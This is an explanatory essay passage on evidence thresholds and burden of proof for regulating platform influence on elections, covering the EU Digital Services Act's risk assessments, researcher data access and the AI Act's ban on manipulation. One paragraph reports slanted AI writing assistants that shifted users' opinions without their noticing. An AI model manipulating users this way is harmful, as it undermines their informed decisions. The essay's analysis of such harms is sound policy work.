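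The probability also has to be about the claim that the response depends on. Strong evidence that a feed favoured one candidate can justify asking for data or changing the feed, but it does not make it 90% likely that the favouritism decided the election. A court could decide, as Romania's did, that unfair exposure is enough to annul a vote. It would then need to be sure of the unfair exposure and explain why that alone justifies a new election.

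The formula assumes that acting prevents all the harm. If a data request could prevent only a quarter of it, the avoidable cost of a miss would fall from 9 to 2.25 and the threshold would rise to 31%. Weak remedies therefore need more evidence than effective ones with the same costs.

Officials usually have options between a drastic response and doing nothing. If they think there is a 50% chance that someone manipulated an election, they should demand the platform's records at once, because the records may move that probability towards 0% or 90%. This works only if the records arrive before the winner takes office.

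### Who sets the costs and who has to prove what

Two people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about what to do. A losing candidate may consider wrongly annulling an election no worse than letting a stolen one stand, which lowers the threshold for annulment to 50%. A platform may treat every data request as a threat to its trade secrets and consider an unfounded request nine times as bad as failing to make a justified one, which raises the threshold for a request to 90%. Neither the candidate nor the platform should set the threshold alone.

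Orben and Matias suggest leaving the thresholds to panels of affected people or members of the public, or to "science courts" of experts who make rapid assessments. Either body would be more credible if it set the thresholds before an election, when nobody knows which side they will help. Orben and Matias also want policymakers to start testing remedies before scientists have finished proving the harm. This makes sense for cheap, reversible remedies, since testing one can also provide evidence about the harm.

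Liu and colleagues put the burden of proof on people who claim that YouTube polarises its users, which is reasonable for effects that outsiders can test. Ravi Iyer of the University of Southern California told British MPs in June 2026 that companies should bear the burden because the harms of social media design are so clear, according to Computer Weekly's *Platforms must shoulder burden of proof for social media design*. But the two sides dispute how clear the harms are. A better reason to put the burden on companies is that they hold the data and can run the experiments.

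Orben and Matias would require less evidence to start testing a remedy if a company obstructs independent research and hides its own, so that companies are not rewarded for failing to investigate. But secrecy does not prove covert influence. Suppose the probability that a company exerts covert influence is 10%, and that 90% of companies that do so would refuse to share data, as would 70% of the others because of privacy or trade secrets. A refusal would then raise that probability only to 12.5%.

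A legal duty to share data makes a refusal more informative. If only 10% of innocent companies would break the law by refusing, compared with 50% of guilty ones, a refusal raises the probability that a company is guilty from 10% to 36%. That is still far too low for a drastic response but enough to justify trying a safeguard.

A company could reasonably be required to show, with an equivalence test, that its system's influence falls within limits agreed in advance. It should not have to prove that the system has no influence at all. Even the equivalence test may be impossible to pass if it has to rule out very small effects on votes.

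### Risk reports and data access in the European Union

Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act require platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their services, including risks to elections. The duty applies even if nobody has shown that a platform caused harm. This fits the principle that a response needs less evidence when it would do little harm if the suspicion were wrong.

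*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports from a conference talk that the law now covers some 25 services. ChatGPT is among them, classed as a search engine because the law has no category for very large AI platforms. Bruns also notes that platforms make the first assessment of their own risks, which lets them ask themselves easy questions.

Outside auditors then examine the safeguards, and the companies publish the results every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found the documents so long and legalistic that they built an AI tool to search them. The Commission can challenge an assessment, as it did in its preliminary finding against TikTok.

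Some protections do not depend on evidence of influence. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), platforms should not steer users towards a feed based on profiling, and should stop profiling those who choose a feed without it. These measures do users little harm if the suspicion of influence proves false.

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, by the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains the two ways researchers can get data under Article 40. They can ask a platform directly for public data, such as posts. For data that only the platform holds, they apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, have disclosed their funding, can keep the data secure and need it to study systemic risks in the EU. They must also promise to publish their results free of charge.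 These checks are sensible, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic who collected Facebook data.

Researchers have been able to apply for platforms' non-public data since October 29, 2025, according to RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, and were still assessing them. On access to public data, the Commission had opened several proceedings, accepted commitments from the shopping site AliExpress, and fined X. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes significant legal, technical and organisational barriers that still hinder research.

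Non-public data could in principle include the results of a platform's own experiments, which would help researchers assess claims about effects as well as exposure. But Article 40 does not let researchers run new experiments on a platform's users. An application about TikTok's test on American users might also fail, because the research has to concern risks in the EU.

Researchers elsewhere often have less data. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). A British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers to access (Smart Data Research UK, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*). Meta has agreed to default time limits for American teenagers, subject to court approval,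 and outsiders will also need data to find out whether this remedy works.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act sets a much higher bar, because it bans a practice outright instead of asking a company to assess a risk. Under Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, an AI system breaks the ban on manipulation if it meets four conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
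2. Its aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A regulator needs a counterfactual and evidence of either an effect on decisions or an aim to produce one. It need not prove that the company meant to distort anyone's behaviour, or wait for harm that is reasonably likely. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it makes sense to demand strong evidence.

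Few measured effects would clearly meet all four conditions. Facebook's emotion experiment changed one word in a thousand, which is hardly a material distortion. The slanted writing assistants come closer, because they shifted opinions and most users denied being influenced, but a changed opinion about fracking is not yet a decision, let alone a harmful one. Even if James Vicary's cinema sales figures had been real and an AI system had shown the messages, the ban might not have applied, because buying popcorn on impulse is not significant harm.

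The ban is also poorly suited to small effects on very large numbers of people. A system that shifted just enough votes to reverse the 2016 result in Wisconsin might not have appreciably impaired any single voter's ability to decide. The Digital Services Act is better suited to these effects because it requires platforms to assess risks to an election as a whole.
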